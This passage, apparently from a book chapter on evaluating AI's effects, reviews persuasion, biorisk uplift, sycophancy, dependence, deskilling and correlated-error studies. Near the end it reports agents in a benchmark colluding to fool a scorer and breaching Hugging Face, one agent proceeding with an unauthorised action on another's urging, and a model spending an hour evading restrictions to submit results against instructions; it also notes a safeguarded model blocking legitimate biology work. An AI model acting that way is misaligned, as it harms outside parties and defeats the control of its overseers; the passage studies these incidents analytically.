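Persuasion can be done entirely in text, so there may be no practical step left for the user to carry out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

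The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament, debaters who had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. Cash prizes of up to £1,000 gave the more skilled groups a reason to try hard. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, in points on the scale, and how much further the AI moved it:

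| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the coaching experiment alone, while the other figures combine three experiments. During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

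The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Its messages had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At about 55 words every 92 seconds, it did as well as the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. A messaging service that limited the length and speed of messages might therefore remove most of the AI's advantage without changing the model, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

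In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

These experiments could detect effects that Hong's could not, partly because each group of human persuaders held about 1,000 conversations. A 0-to-100 rating also carries more information than a success-or-failure result. For such ratings, the variance σ² replaces p(1 − p) in the formula. If opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's initial opinions (an invented figure), detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 16 × 20² / 5² = 256 conversations per group.

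A strong effect in a paid study is not enough to predict how much harm a propagandist could do. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger, typically for 14 minutes, and a propagandist would first have to get that attention. The effects also faded. At follow-up, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. Lasting influence would probably require repeated conversations, which the experiments did not test.

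### Decisions before release

In biology, developers have had to decide with much weaker evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon, one group with the internet alone and another also with Claude. By the formula, a trial with groups of ten could reliably detect a change in a yes-or-no outcome only if it were very large, such as from 18% to 82%. The graders gave detailed marks, which can reveal smaller differences, but they marked written plans, not laboratory work.

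Zhang and colleagues report that such trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calls the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Hong's participants later had access to the same model, and their results could not rule this out either. The planned comparison in that trial found no effect, so a scientist would not claim one from it, but a developer trying to exclude serious uplift has to consider the upper end of the interval.

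Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, defines them by what a model adds to a particular kind of person. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 because several of the weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 remained, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

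Part of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, came from teams of experts who used the model for up to 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from the system card. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed poor judgement about which ideas were new and which details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

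Those estimates of time saved are people's guesses about what would have happened without the model. The programmers in METR's trial made similar guesses and were wrong even about the direction of the effect. The low feasibility scores are stronger evidence because they are based on work the teams produced. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.1 but objects that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, notes that the decision depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

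Several of OpenAI's recent evaluations test the model alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model tries to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can complete. These tests can reveal a new capability before anyone has found a use for it. Like other tests of a model alone, they do not measure uplift, and a simulated laboratory leaves out the manual work that novices found difficult in Hong's trial.

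After estimating the risk, the developer has to decide who gets which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos. Both have the same capabilities, so the difference in risk must come from the safeguards and the users. This puts much of the protection outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although the developer still provides it.

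Such safeguards also hinder legitimate research. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can develop only by growing the pathogen they want to stop. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is equally robust. If so, most of the requests it no longer blocks were probably harmless. The drop alone does not confirm this, because blocks would also fall if more dangerous requests were getting through.

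## Effects that build up over repeated use

Most trials of people using language models last an hour or a day, but some effects take weeks or months to appear. A person may come to rely on a chatbot, grow attached to it, change their beliefs or lose a skill they no longer practise. Suppose the imaginary tax service fills in a filer's form correctly every year and explains each entry. An evaluator who checks each answer would find nothing wrong, but after five years of using the service the filer may no longer be able to tell whether a form is right.

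### Three ways to miss a gradual effect

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why the usual safety tests miss such effects. Most tests score one response to one prompt. Harmful behaviour can be *compositional*, meaning that each response looks harmless but repeating them does damage. For example, a chatbot might take the user's side in every quarrel with a friend. Harmful behaviour can also be *emergent*, appearing only after several turns. Another study led by Ibrahim found that models express feelings or a sense of self disproportionately often in the later turns of a conversation.

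Test designers also usually assume a "universal" user. Researchers or paid workers write the prompts, but real users differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to these differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and that whether they refuse a dangerous request depends on who the user appears to be.

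The tests score the model's text but don't measure its effect on the reader. Software can label a response as manipulative, but only a study of people can show whether the response changed anyone's decision.

Longer tests solve only the first of these problems. In the benchmark *CoMPASS* (2026), the user withdraws from other people over many turns and becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot, and the benchmark measures whether the chatbot encourages this. Its designers chose such extreme behaviour because encouraging it would be wrong whether or not companion chatbots are good for people in general. But a model's score does not show how many real users become dependent.

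Ibrahim and colleagues propose that once an experiment has linked a behaviour to an effect on people, developers can test each new model for the behaviour alone, which is much cheaper than repeating the human study. Establishing the link is harder, because researchers cannot ethically expose people to the serious harms they most want to understand.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it. The results on fixed test sets, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those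 of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version before release had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

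The model then flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have made the model sycophantic in combination. One change rewarded the model in training for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable ones. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and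 had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

The A/B test was far more realistic than a benchmark because it involved real users, but it measured whether they liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. This supports Ibrahim's third point. The episode is weaker evidence that harm takes weeks to detect, because the problem was clear within days and a simple test for sycophancy might have caught it before release.

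OpenAI added such tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against the release is testers' judgement. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early and announce even subtle updates. It said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so its testing had also fallen behind a change in use.

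### Trials over several weeks

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial of how chatbot use affects people emotionally. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with a free choice of topic, a set personal topic each day or a set non-personal one. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

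For the same amount of time, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. The largest of these differences, in dependence, was about 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Comparing people at equal times leaves out any harm from longer use, and the engaging voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text.

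In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and had less contact with others, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between people at the start. But the researchers did not assign the extra time, so it may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

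Across all conditions, loneliness and contact with other people fell slightly. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. A week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) shows why a control group matters. Loneliness fell by 0.92 points a day among people who used a chatbot, but by 1.42 points a day in the control group. The chatbot did seem to bring short-term relief, because on four of the seven days its users were significantly less lonely after a session than people in the control group.

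Averages can also hide harm to a small group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of whether effects build up. The researchers altered the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

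In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. A one-session test would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold, and developers often train models on first impressions like these. People hardly differed in how helpful they rated the two kinds of versions.

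Attachment developed differently from enjoyment. Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while their feeling that the AI understood them declined. Much of this increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Their beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted over the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

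Other long-term results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. If the two groups were about equal in size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

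*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice. Among those who kept using a social chatbot, neither the intensity of their use nor how much they told the chatbot about themselves predicted their later well-being (the estimates were −0.02 and 0.01, and both intervals included zero). These estimates exclude people who stopped using the chatbot. The paper's title still links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. That indirect effect is possible, but harder to establish from surveys than from a trial. CoMPASS, however, cites a 2026 study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

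Together, these studies suggest that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a month has little effect on the average person's well-being. They provide much less evidence about people who talk to one for hours a day over several years.

### Skills after the help is gone

Testing for a loss of skill requires taking the AI away again. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that depend on whether people have used the AI before and whether they have it now. The imaginary tax service can illustrate them, with invented shares of correct returns:

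| | Without the service now | With the service now |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it before | 70% | 80% |
| Used it for a year | 65% | 77% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain for a first-time user, 80 − 70 = 10 points. The *habituation effect* is the change in assisted work after a year of use, 77 − 80 = −3 points, perhaps because people check less carefully. These two effects add up to the *global effect*, 7 points, which compares giving everyone the service all year with never introducing it. The *skilling effect* is the change in unaided work after the same year of use, 65 − 70 = −5 points.

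A common type of trial would get the global effect wrong. If researchers allow the service on a random half of each person's returns, the same people supply both the assisted and the unaided results. If this partial use changes people as much as constant use would, the measured benefit after a year would be only 77 − 65 = 12 points, because their unaided results have become worse. METR's trial with programmers also randomised individual tasks, so practice with AI could have affected their unaided work. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some people always have the AI, some never have it and the rest start or stop at random times. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed took repeated exposure into account.

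The best-known field evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study of experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that helps to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it. But only 19 doctors took part, the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. The study was observational, so the drop may have had nothing to do with skill.

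Experiments on learning are easier to control but much shorter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the researchers also estimated each person's underlying ability. Later skill was more closely related to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin with 52 participants, in which novice programmers with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors. They also didn't work significantly faster.

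AI can also improve learning. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which students did better with an AI tutor than with active learning in class. The researchers designed the tutor to teach, whereas an ordinary assistant usually just supplies the answer. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that results vary substantially with how the AI helps, so a single figure for AI's effect on skill would mean little.

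Records of everyday AI use cannot show whether people have lost skills, because they don't measure what people can still do without AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), for example, infers a loss of skill from a three-wave survey in which the share of people who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. That increase shows growth in use, but most of those people may have kept their skills. Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

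### When users adapt to the system

If people change in response to a system, data from before its release no longer describe its users. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for the settings of a system and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once the system is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the system does on a case Z, then the *performative risk* is the average loss on the cases the system itself brings about:

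PR(θ) = E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

A test on old data draws each example Z from the distribution produced under an earlier system. A setting θ* is a *stable point* if no other setting has a lower average loss on D(θ*), the distribution of data from users of a system with that setting. Retraining a system at a stable point on data from its own users would leave it unchanged.

Suppose a tax return has ten steps and the tax service does θ of them. Filers who have never used the service need help with 4 steps. They forget some of what the service does for them, so the number of steps they need help with rises to y = 4 + 0.5θ. The developer uses the squared mismatch (y − θ)² as the loss. On the old data, θ = 4 is perfect. But once filers have adapted to it, they need help with 6 steps and the loss is 4. If the developer retrains the service after each adaptation, the results are:

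| Round | Steps the service does | Steps filers then need help with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 0.06 |

The process approaches a stable point at θ = 8, where the service does exactly the 8 steps that filers need help with. The developer's figures improve in every round, but filers end up needing twice as much help as at the start.

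Measuring the lost skill does not by itself change where retraining ends up. Suppose the developer adds 4 points of loss for every step that filers cannot do alone, so that the loss becomes (y − θ)² + 4y. In each round of retraining, y comes from data already collected, so the new term is the same for every θ and the service still ends up at 8, with a loss of 0 + 32 = 32. A developer who took the filers' adaptation into account would minimise (4 − 0.5θ)² + 4(4 + 0.5θ), which is lowest at θ = 4, with a loss of 4 + 24 = 28. Perdomo and colleagues call such a setting *performatively optimal* and show that it can differ from the stable point. Users might not prefer it, however, because filers who had adapted to θ = 4 would need help with 6 steps and would probably favour a version that did 6 in a short A/B test.

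Retraining reaches a stable point only if people's response is weak enough. In this example, that means filers forget less than one step for each step the service adds. With a stronger response, retraining would keep adding steps until the service did all ten. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds similar results for retraining language models. None of these results guarantees that a stable point is good for users.

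Perdomo and colleagues assume that a system produces the same D(θ) whenever someone deploys it, which does not fit habits and skills that change slowly. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response also depend on the population's current state. If filers' needs move half the remaining distance to their new level each year, those with θ = 4 need help with 5 steps after one year, 5.5 after two and eventually 6. A one-year trial would detect only half the final increase. In practice, developers do not know how strongly or how quickly people will respond, so they have to estimate both from trials or by monitoring real use.

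### Memory and unannounced updates

Many chatbots now store information from earlier conversations and use it in later ones. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question, and a tester with a new account sees only what a new user would. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Over four weeks of short conversations, Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the model had access to a person's earlier chats and found no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people considered it. That may be too little use for memory to matter much, but the result is a reason not to assume that memory strengthens every effect.

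Updates make long studies harder to interpret. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of launching it in ChatGPT. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If participants in a year-long study became more dependent after such an update, the researchers could not easily tell whether the new version or the months of use caused it. Wang and Baiocchi's methods assume that the system stays fixed during a trial, but their staggered start dates could still help, because some participants would first use the new version after months in the study and others in their first week. If only the long-term users became more dependent, the new version alone could not explain it.

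An update can also affect people because they are used to the old version. When Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others at changes in the model's voice or personality. CoMPASS cites a study that documented grief in an online community for people with AI partners when one version of a model replaced another. A company that compares the two versions on the same questions cannot detect this effect, since the new version may answer all of them better and still upset someone attached to the old one.

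## Effects of many users and agents acting at once

Some effects appear only when many people rely on the same model or when many agents work at the same time. A trial that studies each person separately can miss these effects, even if it follows people for years.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 firms each make an important decision on the advice of a person or a model, and each has a 1% chance of deciding badly. If every firm has its own adviser and the advisers' errors are independent, about 10 firms decide badly, and the chance that more than 20 do is about 0.15%. If all the firms ask one model the same question, there is a 99% chance that none decides badly and a 1% chance that all of them do.

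Real cases lie between these extremes. For example, the firms might be split evenly among ten models whose errors are independent of one another:

| | Average number of failures | More than 50 firms fail | More than 150 fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent advisers | 10 | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| Ten models, 100 firms each | 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | almost never |
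| One model | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With ten models, a failure of at least 100 firms is almost ten times as likely as with one, but a failure of all 1,000 is practically impossible. Whether ten models are better than one depends on how many failures the economy can absorb. If the harm grows in proportion to the failures, all three arrangements cause the same harm on average. If other firms can take over the work of 100 failed firms but not of 1,000, ten models are much safer than one.

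A test with a single firm gives the same result, 1%, in all three cases, however precise it is. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the correlation ρ between two firms' failures. With *n* firms and a failure rate *p*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

In this example it is about 3 when ρ is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1 and 99 when ρ is 1, so even a weak correlation between pairs of firms makes the total much less predictable.

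Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for company. Using accurate models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

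The researchers also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had ranked applicants independently, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Five or six firms with independent rankings would have left about the same share of applicants without an interview as these 20 did. Not all of these rejections reflect shared error, because some applicants suited the job badly and independent recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

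The same problem affects most measurements of shared error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions. But if both get the easiest 80% right and the rest wrong, they agree on every question, possibly only because some questions are harder than others.

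*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. These correlations are high partly because each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Even two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. People who rely on these models would still all be wrong on the same questions. But to find out whether AI has made this worse, researchers would need to know how often the human forecasters it replaces were wrong on the same questions.

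If shared models cause harm, individual firms may have no reason to avoid them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. A firm that ran its own trial would then favour the shared rule. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that sharing may benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those with offers have more firms to choose from. Applicants whom the shared model ranks low are worse off.

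### Similar stories and metaphors

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), some people wrote short stories using ideas from GPT-4 and others wrote without them. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were more similar to one another. Each writer had good reason to use the AI, and only someone who compared the stories could see the loss of variety.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) looked for the same effect in the models. It gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different models often gave very similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reports that nearly all compared time to a river or a weaver.

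In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this example with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. If two people each asked a randomly chosen one of these models, both would get a river about 65% of the time. Weavers appeared in only 13.6% of responses, slightly fewer than pickpockets, and many other images, such as a train or a glacier, were rarer still.

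Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but doubt that *Artificial Hivemind* shows a general loss of variety. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. *Artificial Hivemind* also treated two answers as convergent if software scored their similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed this threshold, because both answered the same request in a similar style. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request and style don't explain all of the similarity.

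The original paper had no human answers for comparison, and many people might also think of a river. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did include people and found that, on creative tasks, models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. The effect on published writing is harder to estimate because real users make different requests and edit the results. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

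### Too many reports for a small team

Uses of a language model that are harmless individually can also cause problems when there are many of them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and language models have made it much easier to send them bug reports and code. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, wrote that about 20% of the security reports the project had received that year were worthless AI-written text, and only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a team of seven, sometimes for hours. In January 2026 the project announced that it would stop paying rewards for security reports.

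By these figures, about three quarters of the reports were wrong but not obviously written by AI, so AI was only part of the problem. Stenberg has also praised researchers whose AI tools found many genuine bugs in curl. But a trial that measured how quickly people could write a report would have counted every worthless one as a gain in productivity, because it would have left out the time volunteers had to spend reading it.

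### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also influence one another directly. In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to some of its servers and obtained limited private data. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

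The agents' written reasoning indicates that they were trying to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents were mistaken about the scoring rules, and the attack did not improve their scores.

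A small test could easily have missed this behaviour. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find such a channel on its own. A test of 20 separate agents would have a 98% chance of missing the behaviour, but among 10,000 agents, at least one would almost certainly find the channel. The others could then discover it by coming across that agent's messages.

The agents also influenced one another's behaviour. After one agent showed that an attack on Hugging Face could work, the share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Some agents refused to join in. A test with only one agent includes no messages from other agents, so it cannot show which agents would give in to them.

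METR believes the group achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the agents also got in one another's way, and they never found a general method of fooling the scorer during the period METR studied. Without a comparison group of agents that could not communicate, METR could not determine how much the cooperation helped. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on other AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. Those agents made mistakes, and Chen and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of why the tools used to monitor agents must also be evaluated.

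There had been signs of all three factors to which OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The report calls their combination "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another by 12 May, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. On 27 June staff investigating an alert found ExploitGym agents using the shared service to communicate, but saw no need to stop the run. The agents then used the service so heavily that it went down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents began communicating again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

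The incident was therefore partly predictable. Benchmark scores gave no sign of it, but OpenAI had good reason to expect from its training records that agents would communicate again. The scale and the target were much harder to foresee. Even one of the independent investigators later published an account titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The incident also does not show that agents in ordinary products are likely to behave this way. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with ChatGPT's harness and instructions, it found that the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing what had gone wrong in this one.

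### A model that worked for longer than its tests

A single agent may also behave differently when it works for much longer than it did in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model, then paused its use after it behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured.

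In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to its website. It spent an hour getting around restrictions that should have prevented this, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of these entries during another company's evaluation, so one agent's unauthorised action changed another agent's test result.

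In other cases, each step looked acceptable and the problem was visible only in the whole sequence. OpenAI therefore built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines a session as a whole and can pause it. When it replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Because the replays came from known failures, they are weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

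OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The case supports this, but these failures may have been foreseeable. A longer test with conflicting instructions might have revealed the unauthorised submission before anyone used the model for real work. OpenAI does not report how many sessions went well, so outsiders cannot estimate how often such failures occur or whether a similar model would have fewer.

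## Why evaluators fall behind the applications

OpenAI built its tests for long sessions only after its model had misbehaved in real work. Outside evaluators tend to be even later. They need access to a model before they can test it, and to measure its effect on people, they have to recruit participants, collect results and publish them. By then developers have usually released newer models, and users have found new uses for them.

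### Studies that outlast their models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and tracks which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

The table compares this with three studies: Bean's trial of medical advice, Hong's laboratory trial, and METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers on how much AI tools helped them. The last column shows the time from the end of data collection to publication, divided by seven weeks.

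| Study | Data collected | Published | Wait | Typical leads in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August–October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months | about 10 |
| Hong and colleagues | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months | about 4 |
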